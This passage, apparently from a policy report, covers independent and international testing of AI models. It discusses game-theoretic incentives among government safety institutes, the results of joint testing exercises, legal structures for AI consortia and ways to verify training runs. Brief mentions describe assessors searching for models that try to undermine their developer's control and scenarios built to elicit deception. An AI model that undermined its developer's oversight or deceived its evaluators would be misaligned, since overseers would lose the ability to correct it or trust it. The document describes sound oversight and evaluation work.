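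The fourth assessor, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for models that try to undermine their developer's control. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published by Apollo, says that Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work, which helps readers judge a reassuring report. Apollo also helped design the deception scenarios that OpenAI used on Claude in 2025. That experience is valuable, but Apollo may be slow to notice faults in methods it helped build.

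Critics say that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors have very narrow access, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule would discourage the employees with the most worrying things to say from coming forward. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

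Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of employee-level access. He thinks it may still satisfy the White House accord, a voluntary agreement on AI safety that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed in September. CNA reports in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* that the signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim to have independent board members meet about compliance by 31 January 2027. Because each company is to hire its own auditor, the accord risks repeating the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

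## Joint testing among governments

Government institutes don't depend on AI companies for their income, so they avoid the conflict of interest that Gujarat's auditors had. But each institute has a reason to leave testing to the others. An institute that tests a model well pays for all the work, and every other government can then use the results at almost no extra cost. If they all wait for someone else to pay, a dangerous model could reach the public untested.

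### Waiting for another institute to test

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models a group that needs only one volunteer. Suppose a test costs 4 to run and is worth 6 to each institute, whoever runs it. An institute that runs the test nets 2. An institute that waits gets 6 if anyone else tests and nothing if nobody does. Each institute therefore wants to run the test if it expects all the others to wait, but not otherwise.

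In the symmetric equilibrium, all $n$ institutes wait with the same probability $q$. Testing and waiting must then be equally good, since otherwise every institute would choose the better one:

$$2 = 6\,(1-q^{\,n-1}), \quad \text{so} \quad q = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{1/(n-1)}.$$

The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one of the others tests. The chance that nobody tests is $q^n$. With two institutes, each waits two-thirds of the time, and the chance that nobody tests is 4/9, or about 44%. With ten, each waits about 96% of the time, and the chance that nobody tests rises to about 64%. In both cases, an institute expects to net only 2, the same as if it always ran the test itself.

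Assigning the job to one institute solves the problem in this model. If the ten agree that Britain will test, Britain nets 2 by testing and nothing by backing out, so the agreement doesn't need a penalty. The other nine get 6 each, and the group's total gain rises from 20 to 56. Groups usually can't reach such an outcome without coordination (Diekmann 1993), because every member would rather somebody else took the job.

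Rotating the lead spreads the cost. Over ten tests, each institute pays once and nets 5.6 per test on average. But the least experienced institute leads as often as the best one. If a competent test would cost it 8, it would lose 2 on its turn and do the work only to keep the rotation going. If each member instead pays 0.4 per test into a pooled fund, each still nets 5.6, and the best-equipped institute can run every test. Members could still withhold their 0.4, so the fund would need conditional pledges or a fixed scale of contributions like CERN's.

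Asking for volunteers and picking one of them to pay doesn't work as well. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that under this rule, larger groups still end up with no volunteers more often than smaller ones. With the same costs and benefits, the chance that nobody volunteers is 25% with two institutes and about 43% with ten.

The 64% figure isn't a forecast, because real institutes talk to one another before they decide. The game also assigns no value to a second test, an assumption that proved wrong the first time governments tested a model together.

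### Three joint exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It has published three joint testing exercises. The United Kingdom and Singapore helped lead all three, so the Network has in effect assigned leadership to the same willing members each time.

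In the first exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, to learn whether three teams could get the same results. They used public benchmarks of school mathematics and reading comprehension, and the American institute added a test in fourteen languages. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) acknowledges that the first two benchmarks were probably too easy to tell strong models apart.

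At first, the three teams' mathematics scores differed by more than 5 percentage points, although all three had shown the model eight worked examples. The teams compared code and transcripts, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from each reply and how long a reply it allowed. Singapore's score then rose by 6.3 points.

| Institute | Mathematics | Reading | Instructions for the reading test |
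|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (89.9% before debugging) | 77.5% | Basic, with four examples |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3% | Basic, with no examples |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7% | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning |

The reading scores differed because the teams had deliberately written different instructions. The American team spent extra time improving its instructions and scored more than 9 points above the British team. Both results can be correct, since the British score is closer to what a casual user would get and the American score is closer to what the model can do with help. The mathematics gap is more worrying, and it shows why a second test can be worth paying for. If Singapore had tested alone, it might have published 89.9%, and nobody would have known to look for the error.

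The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The institutes gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round the models' safety training.

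The best pass rates reached about 99%, but scores were hard to compare across languages because each country's own speakers handled translation and grading. A lower score in Telugu than in French could come from the model, a clumsy translation or a stricter grader. An AI model also graded the replies, and it didn't always agree with the human graders. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), includes common guidelines for translators and graders to limit differences in their work.

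In the third exercise, published in July 2025, the institutes tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two strands. Singapore led the first, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In this strand, two models attempted about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. France and Kenya wrote new tasks. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked the grading in English. They also joined Canada, France and Kenya in translating the tasks and grading the results in their own languages.

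The agents passed about 40% of the safety checks in English. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, far below the 99% in the second exercise. The models and topics had also changed, so the difficulty of making agents safe may explain only part of the drop. The two other models used as judges disagreed with human graders about 23% and 28% of the time, usually because they were too lenient, so a small gap between two languages is weak evidence of a real difference unless people have checked the grades.

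The British institute led the second strand, on hacking. It worked with the EU's AI Office and Australia to run two open-weight models on two public benchmarks. The three teams first used identical settings, then each changed different ones. Raising the amount of text a model could use per attempt from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. Making the models' choices more random lowered one model's scores and barely affected the other's. The models also ran into faults in the test machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may understate what they could do.

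The published summary labels the six models A to F, so a ministry that wants to buy an AI agent can't use the results to avoid the less safe ones. Anonymity may have made it easier to include commercial models, and the Australian government says the aim was to improve methods, not to rank models.

The United States did not take part in the third exercise, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026). The published lists of participants in the second don't include it either. The paper found no joint exercise by the Network after the third. Some members have continued testing in pairs. For *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the Singaporean and South Korean institutes agreed on 12 routine office and web tasks and common grading criteria, then built separate test environments to see whether that changed the findings. Duplicating work in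 this way is useful because it can expose mistakes that one shared environment would hide.

### A new name and a common guide

In December 2025 the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had removed "safety" from their names earlier that year. The new focus was the science of measurement, which is easier for governments to agree on than what counts as safe. The United States hosted the December meeting in San Diego. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) will keep advocating for US interests in the Network. The narrower focus probably made it easier for the United States to stay in the Network.

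In February 2026 the members published their shared view that evaluators should state the purpose of a test, describe the method well enough for others to repeat it, check transcripts for errors, report uncertainty and consider different languages. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members had not settled what information evaluators should share, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI system instead of just the model inside it.

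In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is mainly for third-party evaluators and addresses several of the problems from the first exercise. The guide recommends that evaluators always score answers in the same way, but it lets them tailor the instructions to each model when they want its best performance. They should refine those instructions on one set of questions and report results on another, typically keeping 20% to 30% of the questions for the final test. They should also record which company's servers ran the model, because its performance can vary between servers.

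The guide does not explain how to test AI agents, try to break a model's safeguards, measure how much a model helps people do harm, or interpret results. An evaluator could follow it fully and still not know whether a model would help someone attack a power grid. The Network plans to give particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

Shared methods make results easier to compare and mistakes easier to find, and they save new evaluators a lot of work. But the guide does not require a government to test a particular model, tell the others what it found, or delay a release.

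Without such duties, better methods could even encourage institutes to wait for others to test. Suppose the ten institutes' methods differ so much that each values another's test at only 3, but its own still at 6. The chance that nobody tests is then about 30%. If common methods raise the value of another's test to 6, the chance goes back up to 64%. The cost of testing would have to fall from 4 to 2 to bring it back to 30%. Members that agree on how to test should therefore also agree on who will test what.

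### What members can see and what they can say

The American and British institutes have agreements with several companies to test models before release. Most other members depend on open-weight models or on services that anyone can buy, so they can't warn their governments about a closed model until the public has it. Even paid access can disappear, as it did in June 2026.

The institutes also differ in legal standing and resources. France's evaluation institute, INESIA, is a federation of four existing state bodies. When it launched in early 2025, LeMagIT's *INESIA* (2025) reported that it had no legal status and would mainly give advisory opinions. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, is a regulator. Kenya wrote tasks, translated them and analysed transcripts for the third exercise, but was not among the three institutes that ran the hacking tests. An institute that never runs the models will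 find it hard to check the work of the institutes that run them.

Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible, but it would withhold sensitive material on weapons and hacking, along with methods for defeating safeguards. This is sensible, but these findings are often the ones other governments need most. Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States can share them through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The other six members don't belong to the alliance, so they may learn less or learn it later.

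Governments also want good relations with their own countries' AI companies, which bring investment and sell to their armed forces. If a critical report on one of those companies would do damage that its home government values at 3, and the test costs 4, the government would lose 7 and gain only 6. It won't test, even though the result would be worth 60 to the ten members together. Although the home government often has the best access to the model, giving it the lead can mean that the test isn't run.

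Criticising a foreign rival is easier. In September 2025, CAISI published an unfavourable evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The findings may well be right, but they would be more convincing if an institute from a country with less at stake had repeated the tests.

### Recognising, sharing and paying for tests

Mutual recognition would let one government rely on another's tests instead of repeating them. OECD countries already do this for chemicals. Since 1981, they have had to accept safety data from one another's laboratories if the laboratories followed agreed test guidelines and standards of good practice, though each country still decides whether a chemical is safe enough to sell. AI institutes could similarly accept one another's data and draw their own conclusions. This would suit the Network, whose guide leaves out the interpretation of results.

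If one test costs 4 units, ten members that each test the same model spend 40. If one institute tests it and there is a one-in-five chance that a randomly chosen second institute repeats the test, the expected cost is 4.8. Repeat tests would catch some honest errors and make it harder for a developer to shop around for the most lenient institute. However, developers update their models every few weeks, whereas a chemical stays the same. Members should therefore recognize a result only for the version tested, and recognition should end when the developer makes a significant change.

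Tiered access could help governments share dangerous findings. The public would get a summary, all members would learn how serious a problem was and which model had it, and only cleared staff would see how to reproduce it. But the testing institute would decide what is sensitive, so it could hide a finding that merely embarrasses a company from its own country. A sensible rule would let the institute withhold the steps to reproduce a serious problem but require it to disclose that the problem exists. Staff from another member could check a sample of its decisions.

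A common fund could pay for computing and staff in institutes that can't afford them, and could pay an institute in a neutral country to test a model that the developer's home government would rather not test. NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a broader arrangement under the United Nations, combining shared scientific and safety capacity with a common framework for evaluating frontier models. But even a funded institute can't get access to an unreleased model unless the developer agrees or a government with power over the developer insists.

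### The call for an international body

A permanent body with its own staff would avoid the volunteer's dilemma because testing would be its job. Gizmodo reported that in June 2026, after a similar statement from Anthropic, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could also help the world slow frontier development when necessary.

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September. Hindustan Times (2026) counted 22 leaders among its supporters, including the president of the European Commission. The leaders asked companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to trusted evaluation.

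The leaders also asked UN members to look into creating a body under the UN that would write common standards, enable verification and convene governments once a model's capabilities passed agreed thresholds. As Hindustan Times points out, the statement doesn't create that body, define the thresholds or require any testing. Five of the Network's ten members (Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore) supported the statement at the launch. The United States and Britain, which have the best access to unreleased models, did not, nor did France or China.

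The American government objected to the whole approach. President Trump told the UN that the United States would reject any "globalist" plan to control AI, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed new global governance structures, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*. Britain's prime minister preferred to develop safety standards through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026). Without American support, a new body could still test open-weight models and models from companies that cooperate, but it would struggle to get access to the most capable American models before release if Washington objected.

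France followed with its own text, the Paris Call, on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies that included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and said the Network could help make methods and results more comparable. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and build a shared public repository.

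These promises are more useful to poorly funded institutes than anything in the September statement, because companies made some of them. Developers agreed to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems, and the signatories will study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). A repository would cost the other governments very little to use. But the repository depends on somebody running the tests, and the word "non-sensitive" gives each contributor a lot of freedom to leave out unfavorable results.

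Only two of the Network's ten members, Canada and France, were among the first signatories. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. The French announcement gave no timetable, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, joined the talks and supported more exchanges on risk assessment, but stressed that countries could supervise models differently. Britain also took part without signing at first, and offered the expertise of its AI Security Institute. The G20 includes the United States and China, so Britain's presidency could bring them into the same talks on testing standards, though either could then block an agreement.

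## Enforcing commitments across jurisdictions

Nobody can take a signatory of the Paris Call to court for breaking its promises. Partners that pool billions to train a model will want more protection, and how much they get depends partly on the legal form they choose. Suppose the large state (A) accepts the other six partners' money and data, then refuses to start the training run on its supercomputer. The others want A to start the run or, if it won't, to pay them back.

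### Four legal forms

The simplest enforcement mechanism is a contract with an arbitration clause. The partners agree in advance on a place of arbitration, such as Geneva or Singapore, and on how to choose private arbitrators. Any partner that signed can bring a claim. The contract can also let the other partners immediately suspend the votes or access of a partner accused of a breach, with the arbitrators deciding later whether the suspension was justified under the contract.

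The partners could instead own shares in a company, for example a Dutch one. If a partner didn't pay money it had promised, the company could sue, usually in Dutch courts, and the company's articles could suspend that partner's votes. Creditors could seize the company's computers but not the shareholders' own property. The main drawback is that one government has authority over the company. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, and an Amsterdam court suspended its chief executive and put nearly all its shares under outside management. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory.

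According to Libnanews, a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form for joint projects of EU member states, will own the European Future AI Initiative's laboratory. Under the EU's 2022 law on EDICs, at least three member states must take part, and states that contribute nothing can't vote. Companies and non-EU countries can join if the statutes allow it, but the member states together must hold most of the votes, so neither a non-EU country nor a company like AMD could buy control.

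The law of the country where a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC) has its seat determines which courts hear most disputes, including those among members. Members are liable for the EDIC's debts only up to their contributions, unless its statutes set a higher limit. The host country can recognise an EDIC as an international body for sales tax and excise duty, but this doesn't protect it from lawsuits.

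The EDIC law has no procedure for suspending a member, so the initiative's founders need to write one into the statutes. The statutes should cover a state that stops providing GPU-hours, because a court would find those hard to seize. The states plan to reserve time on public machines rather than hand the machines over, so the laboratory may own very little hardware.

A joint undertaking, such as EuroHPC, is a body that the EU sets up. Creditors can't seize its property without permission from the EU's Court of Justice, and its board can usually suspend a defaulting member's vote or end its membership. The EU also has unusual power over its member states. When Poland refused to pay daily fines in a dispute over its judges, the European Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. This works only for breaches of EU law, though, and breaking a promise to partners isn't necessarily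 one.

The fourth form is an organisation created by treaty. Under the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), a member with a complaint first consults the other side and can then ask the chair of the ITER Council to mediate, which should take at most three months. Arbitration follows only if both sides agree to it, so if A belonged to an organisation like this, it could refuse arbitration indefinitely. Outsiders have even fewer options, because the organisation is exempt from lawsuits and enforcement in national courts, according to ITER's *Settlement of disputes*.

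Immunity prevents the host country from using its courts to control a joint project. But ITER must still obey French law on nuclear safety, and France's regulator held up the reactor's assembly in early 2022. An AI treaty could likewise keep the host's safety laws in force, but this would give the host another way to block a training run.

| Form | Who can claim, and where | What claimants can seize | Immunity | Suspending a member |
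|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with arbitration | Signatories, before arbitrators at the agreed place | The loser's commercial property in most countries | States keep theirs unless they waive it; companies have none | As the contract provides |
| Company | The company, shareholders and creditors, usually in its home courts | The company's property | Normally none | Articles can suspend votes or force a sale of shares |
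| EDIC | Members, the EDIC and outsiders, mostly in courts chosen by the seat country's law | The EDIC's property | No general immunity | Founders must write a procedure |
| Joint undertaking | Members and outsiders, in EU or national courts depending on the dispute | Very little without the EU court's permission | EU law protects its property | Board can usually suspend votes or end membership |
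| Treaty organisation | Member states, mainly through negotiation or agreed arbitration | Usually nothing | Broad | Possible only if the treaty allows it |

### Collecting on an arbitration award

Arbitrators can't seize property, so a partner that wins an award may need a court to collect it. The New York Convention of 1958 requires courts in its more than 170 member countries to enforce foreign arbitration awards. If the small state (D) wins $100 million from the chip company (E), D can take the award to a court in any member country where E has property. The court doesn't hear the case again, and it can refuse to enforce the award only for a few reasons, such as an invalid arbitration agreement, a lack of proper notice to E, or a conflict with the country's public policy. Otherwise D can collect as if it had won in a local court.

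Collecting from a state such as A is much harder. A state that agrees to arbitration generally gives up its immunity from the proceedings, but it usually keeps a separate immunity that protects its property from seizure. American and British courts mostly let creditors seize only property that a state uses for commercial purposes. A supercomputer for public research would probably be safe, and a military one almost certainly would be. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay more than $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia lost its last appeal in the Dutch courts in October 2025 and had still not paid by then.

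The partners could avoid much of this by having A place a deposit with a bank in a third country before they send any money or data. The bank would pay them if the arbitrators ruled against A, so they wouldn't have to search for property to seize. But A may be reluctant to lock up a large sum for years.

National security exceptions can prevent a partner from winning an award. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) lets a member withhold any information that the member itself considers would harm its security if shared. If an AI agreement had the same clause, one partner could withhold its best training methods, probably without breaching the agreement.

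Export controls cause a similar problem. The ITER agreement doesn't require any member to transfer equipment or technology in violation of its own export laws. Even without such a clause, arbitrators couldn't make it legal for E to deliver processors if the US government refused a licence. They could award damages, but supply contracts often excuse a company whose government has blocked the delivery.

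Sanctions can also stop a partner that did nothing wrong from recovering what it is owed. Under EU sanctions, Russian companies can't collect on claims over contracts that the sanctions disrupted, and a European court could refuse to enforce an arbitration award on the same grounds.

Compensation may also come too late. If arbitration takes two years and frontier training costs grow at the rate CFG gives, a refund of the original budget will cover only 8% of the cost of training a frontier model by then. Arbitrators could order A to delete its copy of the weights, but they would have no reliable way to check that A had complied.

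### When cooperation enforces itself

Partners may keep their promises without any court if continued cooperation is worth more to them than breaking away. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of this, a partner gets $R$ every year while everyone cooperates. If it breaks the agreement, it gets $T$ that year, but cooperation then ends and it gets only $P$ in each later year. Let $\delta$ be the weight the partner puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's, on a scale from 0 to 1. It keeps cooperating if

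$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \ge T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

With $R = 6$ and $P = 2$, a partner that could get 10 by breaking away needs a weight of at least 0.5. If it could get 22, it needs at least 0.8.

The weight a government gives to future payoffs reflects both its impatience and the chance that the project will survive. A government might value next year's payoff at 90% of this year's and see a one-in-four chance that the project will end anyway. Its weight is then about 0.68 (0.9 × 0.75), so it would cooperate if the payoff from breaking away were 10 but not if it were 22.

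A partner close to a decisive lead is harder to keep in the consortium because it gains more by leaving with the model, which raises $T$, and needs the others less afterwards, which raises $P$. If $T$ is 22 and $P$ rises from 2 to 5, the weight it must place on future payoffs to stay rises from 0.8 to about 0.94. Once $P$ reaches 6, the partner loses nothing when cooperation ends, and no amount of patience will keep it in. The others may anticipate this and stop sharing their best data earlier, which makes leaving even more attractive.

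Chatham House similarly describes the race between the United States and China as a competition for a strategic advantage that rivals could not match. Even if no such advantage exists, a government that believes it does will be hard to hold to an agreement.

The basic model also assumes that the others notice a breach at once. If they detect it with probability $d$ each year, and the cheater keeps getting $T$ until they do, the condition becomes

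$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{(T-R)+d(R-P)}.$$

With a 50% chance of detection, the required weight rises from 0.5 to 0.67 when $T$ is 10, and from 0.8 to 0.89 when $T$ is 22.

The partners can also mistake bad luck for cheating. A weak model update may come from slow equipment, as at Monash in the Tapestry trial. If the partners ended the project over any suspicious result, even an honest consortium would eventually collapse. Green and Porter showed in 1984 that firms in a cartel that can't observe one another's output may need occasional price wars to stay honest, even if nobody has cheated. An AI consortium could similarly suspend cooperation for a limited time, though a short suspension deters cheating less than a permanent break.

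### Penalties that states will accept

A heavier penalty discourages cheating, but it also makes membership riskier for honest states, because inspectors sometimes accuse the wrong one. Take the consortium in which D pays 10 for a model worth 15, for a net gain of 5. Suppose D could gain another 6 by secretly breaking the rules, for example by passing the model to a company that isn't a member. Let $d$ be the chance that D pays a penalty $F$ if it cheats, and $f$ the chance that it pays the same penalty if it doesn't. D joins and obeys the rules only if

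$$(d-f)F \ge 6 \quad \text{and} \quad fF \le 5.$$

Suppose the chance of catching a cheater is $d = 0.5$ and the chance of falsely accusing an honest member is $f = 0.1$. The penalty must then be between 15 and 50 to deter D from cheating while leaving it willing to join. At 15, an honest D expects to lose 1.5 to false accusations, nearly a third of its gain from joining. At 60, it would stay out. If $d$ falls to 0.2, deterring D takes a penalty of at least 60, so no penalty satisfies both conditions.

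Better inspection eases the conflict. If inspectors catch 80% of cheaters and falsely accuse only 2% of honest members, a penalty of about 7.7 is enough, and an honest D expects to lose only 0.15 to false accusations. Spending on inspectors and a fair appeals process can therefore improve compliance more than a larger fine would, and it won't discourage states from joining.

The calculation assumes that D pays the fine. If the consortium cannot collect a fine because D has immunity, its main remaining penalty is to withhold the model. D would lose at most 15 from this, which is the lowest penalty that would deter it with the original inspectors.

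### Sanctions from publication to expulsion

The mildest sanction is to publish a report of the breach. This takes few resources and can hurt a company whose customers care about its reputation, though a government with a compliant press may ignore it. The report must leave out details that would help others copy the breach or evade the next inspection.

Suspending a member's vote also lets the shared work continue. CERN does this to members with large arrears, but two-thirds of all members can restore the vote if the state fell behind for reasons beyond its control. This helps protect countries from being punished for a financial crisis. The sanction has little effect on a member whose vote was never decisive, and a member without a vote has less reason to keep paying.

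Suspending a member's computing time takes effect sooner, and the consortium can reverse it within hours. But the suspension also harms the consortium if the member's staff were using that time for shared work. If the universities (F) prepare everyone's data, for example, the other members lose that help when F's engineers can't log in. The sanction is useless against A because A controls the machine.

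Cutting off access to the model is harsher still. It works well against a member that uses the model through the consortium's servers, but a member with its own copy loses only later versions. A cutoff could harm hospitals and schools because of a ministry's breach, so the consortium should exempt essential services or give them time to switch. Without these protections, other members may decide they can't safely rely on the model, as foreign users of Anthropic's models discovered in June 2026.

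Expulsion does the consortium the most damage. If the model costs 70 and the partners expel D, the other six must each pay about 11.7 for a model worth 15 to each of them. Expelling two partners raises each share to 14, and expelling three raises it to 17.5, which the remaining four wouldn't pay. The consortium therefore can't credibly threaten to expel three partners at once. An expelled state also stops admitting inspectors, so the others know less about what it is doing when they have the most reason to worry.

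### What inspectors can verify

According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), most proposals for international AI agreements would limit training compute. Processors are easier to track than ideas because they are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. The proposed limits range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and governments would have to revise them regularly as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute.

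How easily inspectors can detect a prohibited training run depends heavily on where the limit is set. Meta trained Llama 3.1 with about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations over 30.8 million H100 hours. At that rate, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take 10,000 H100s about 34 days, and inspectors would have a good chance of noticing the building, the electricity supply or the chip purchases. A run of 10<sup>21</sup> operations would take a single server with eight H100s about four days, and nobody could reliably detect it from outside.

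Even at a large data centre, inspectors can't learn what the processors are doing by counting them, because the same machines can train a secret model or serve ordinary customers. A developer could also split a training run over several smaller sites, which has become easier as training over the internet has improved.

If a partner declares a training run, inspectors can check the declaration by repeating parts of the run. Yonadav Shavit proposed a version of this in 2023. The partner regularly saves the weights, records which data it used, and gives the inspectors digital fingerprints of both. The inspectors then choose some segments at random and run them again. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the partner has falsified 5% of them. Repeating 60 segments would catch at least one false segment about 95% of the time, using 6% of the original computation.

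One obstacle to checking a training run by repeating it is that different processors round numbers slightly differently, so even an honest run may not repeat exactly. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh reported in 2024 that they had solved this for three types of Nvidia processor, with models of up to 117 million parameters. The result is encouraging, but a model with 400 billion parameters is about 3,400 times larger, and they did not demonstrate the method at anything near that scale.

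Checking a finished model in use is easier. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a server was running the model its operator had declared. They could distinguish a heavily compressed version from the original almost perfectly after about 300 tokens of output. Inspectors could use such tests to check a claim that a data centre is only serving customers, but the tests wouldn't find processors the operator hadn't declared.

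Inspectors need access to weights or training records for most of these checks. Chatham House argues that China can't accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreements. Inspectors could work in a sealed, jointly controlled facility, but its hardware would need better protection than the processors that researchers broke into with the TEE.fail attack.

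Because the partners have already agreed to share the weights, a consortium can check its own shared run much more easily than it can check that E isn't using the consortium's methods in a secret project.

Promises about a model's behaviour are the hardest to verify. Changing a test's instructions can change the scores, as the government institutes found in their first joint exercise, and Scholefield and colleagues note that the UK institute doesn't treat its tests as proof that a system is safe. A promise to release only safe models is therefore almost impossible to enforce. The partners could instead promise to run a named test and pause if the score passes a set level. An inspector can check whether they did so, although the test may miss the danger.

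### Russia at CERN and ITER

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia, while ITER kept Russia as a full member. Russia's legal position in the two organisations was very different, since it had never been a member of CERN, only an observer with a five-year cooperation agreement.

CERN suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022, and by the end of the month it had stopped exchanging money, materials and staff with Russian institutions. In June, the CERN Council declared that it intended to end its cooperation agreement with Russia when it expired (*Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement*, 2022). The agreement would have renewed for another five years unless either side gave six months' notice. The Council confirmed the decision in December 2023, and cooperation ended on 30 November 2024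 (CERN, 2023). Russian scientists could stay if they worked for institutions outside Russia.

Chatham House, in an essay on a possible CERN for AI, cites the suspension of Russia's observer status as an example of how CERN's structure protects it from the actions of individual states. The example is weaker than it looks, because suspending an observer is much easier than suspending a member. CERN's convention allows two-thirds of all members to remove a member that fails to meet its obligations, but CERN didn't need that power for Russia, which was only an observer.

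Ending the agreement required votes from two-thirds of all CERN members, or 16 of the 23 at the time. CERN doesn't publish its votes, but Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), republished from the outlet T-invariant, says that six members reportedly abstained. If the other 17 all voted to end the agreement, two more abstentions would have let it renew.

CERN also had a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an intergovernmental laboratory near Moscow that gets nearly 80% of its budget from Russia. In June 2024, 13 of the 23 members voted to end it, according to T-invariant. Ending it required a two-thirds majority, so the agreement survived. The institute's existing projects can continue, but it can't start new ones with CERN or send scientists who weren't already involved. If extending the agreement had required a two-thirds majority, the same 13 votes would have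 ended it. A consortium that wants to be able to drop an outside partner should make its agreements expire unless members vote to renew them.

CERN could afford the break with Russia. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running experiments, plus equipment worth 50 million francs over several years. CERN's annual budget is more than a billion francs. Because the process was slow, teams also had over two years to transfer Russian colleagues' tasks and knowledge, and about 90 scientists were able to stay by finding new employers. The roughly 100 doctoral students who had to leave kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses.

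ITER had no comparable option because its rules don't permit members to expel one another, as Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions* notes, citing Euronews. The other members could amend the agreement only by unanimity, and every party, including Russia, would then have to ratify any amendment. They could leave and start again elsewhere, except for the EU, which can't withdraw because it is the host, but they would still owe their shares of ITER's construction costs. If members fail to reach consensus on the annual budget, they can adopt it by a weighted vote, so Russia probably can't stop routine work by itself.

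ITER also depends on Russian parts. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, says Russia is responsible for 25 systems. These include one of the reactor's large ring-shaped magnets (ITER, *Member visit*, 2026) and equipment that powers and protects its superconducting magnets (ITER, *Recent milestones in Russia*). The partners could probably replace some of these, but a new supplier would have to design, build and test them for a project that is already years late. CERN mostly had to find money and reassign staff, which is much easier.

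Both sides also gain from continuing. Russia contributes about a fifth as much as Europe and has equal access to the scientific results, while the other members get parts they would struggle to replace. In repeated-game terms, neither side could gain much by breaking away. The EU was also under little legal pressure to act, at least early in the war, when Science|Business reported that no official EU sanctions applied to fusion technology. Russia still sat on the Council in June 2026, according to ITER (2026), and its science minister visited the site in July.

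Cooperating with a hostile state draws political criticism. European Pravda's *Why Russia still cooperates with Europeans in the nuclear sector* (2026) calls ITER a sanctions exception that works in the aggressor's interest, and argues that Russia gains access to technology with possible military uses. A similar complaint about a frontier AI model would be much harder to dismiss, because a hostile member could use the model itself for military purposes.

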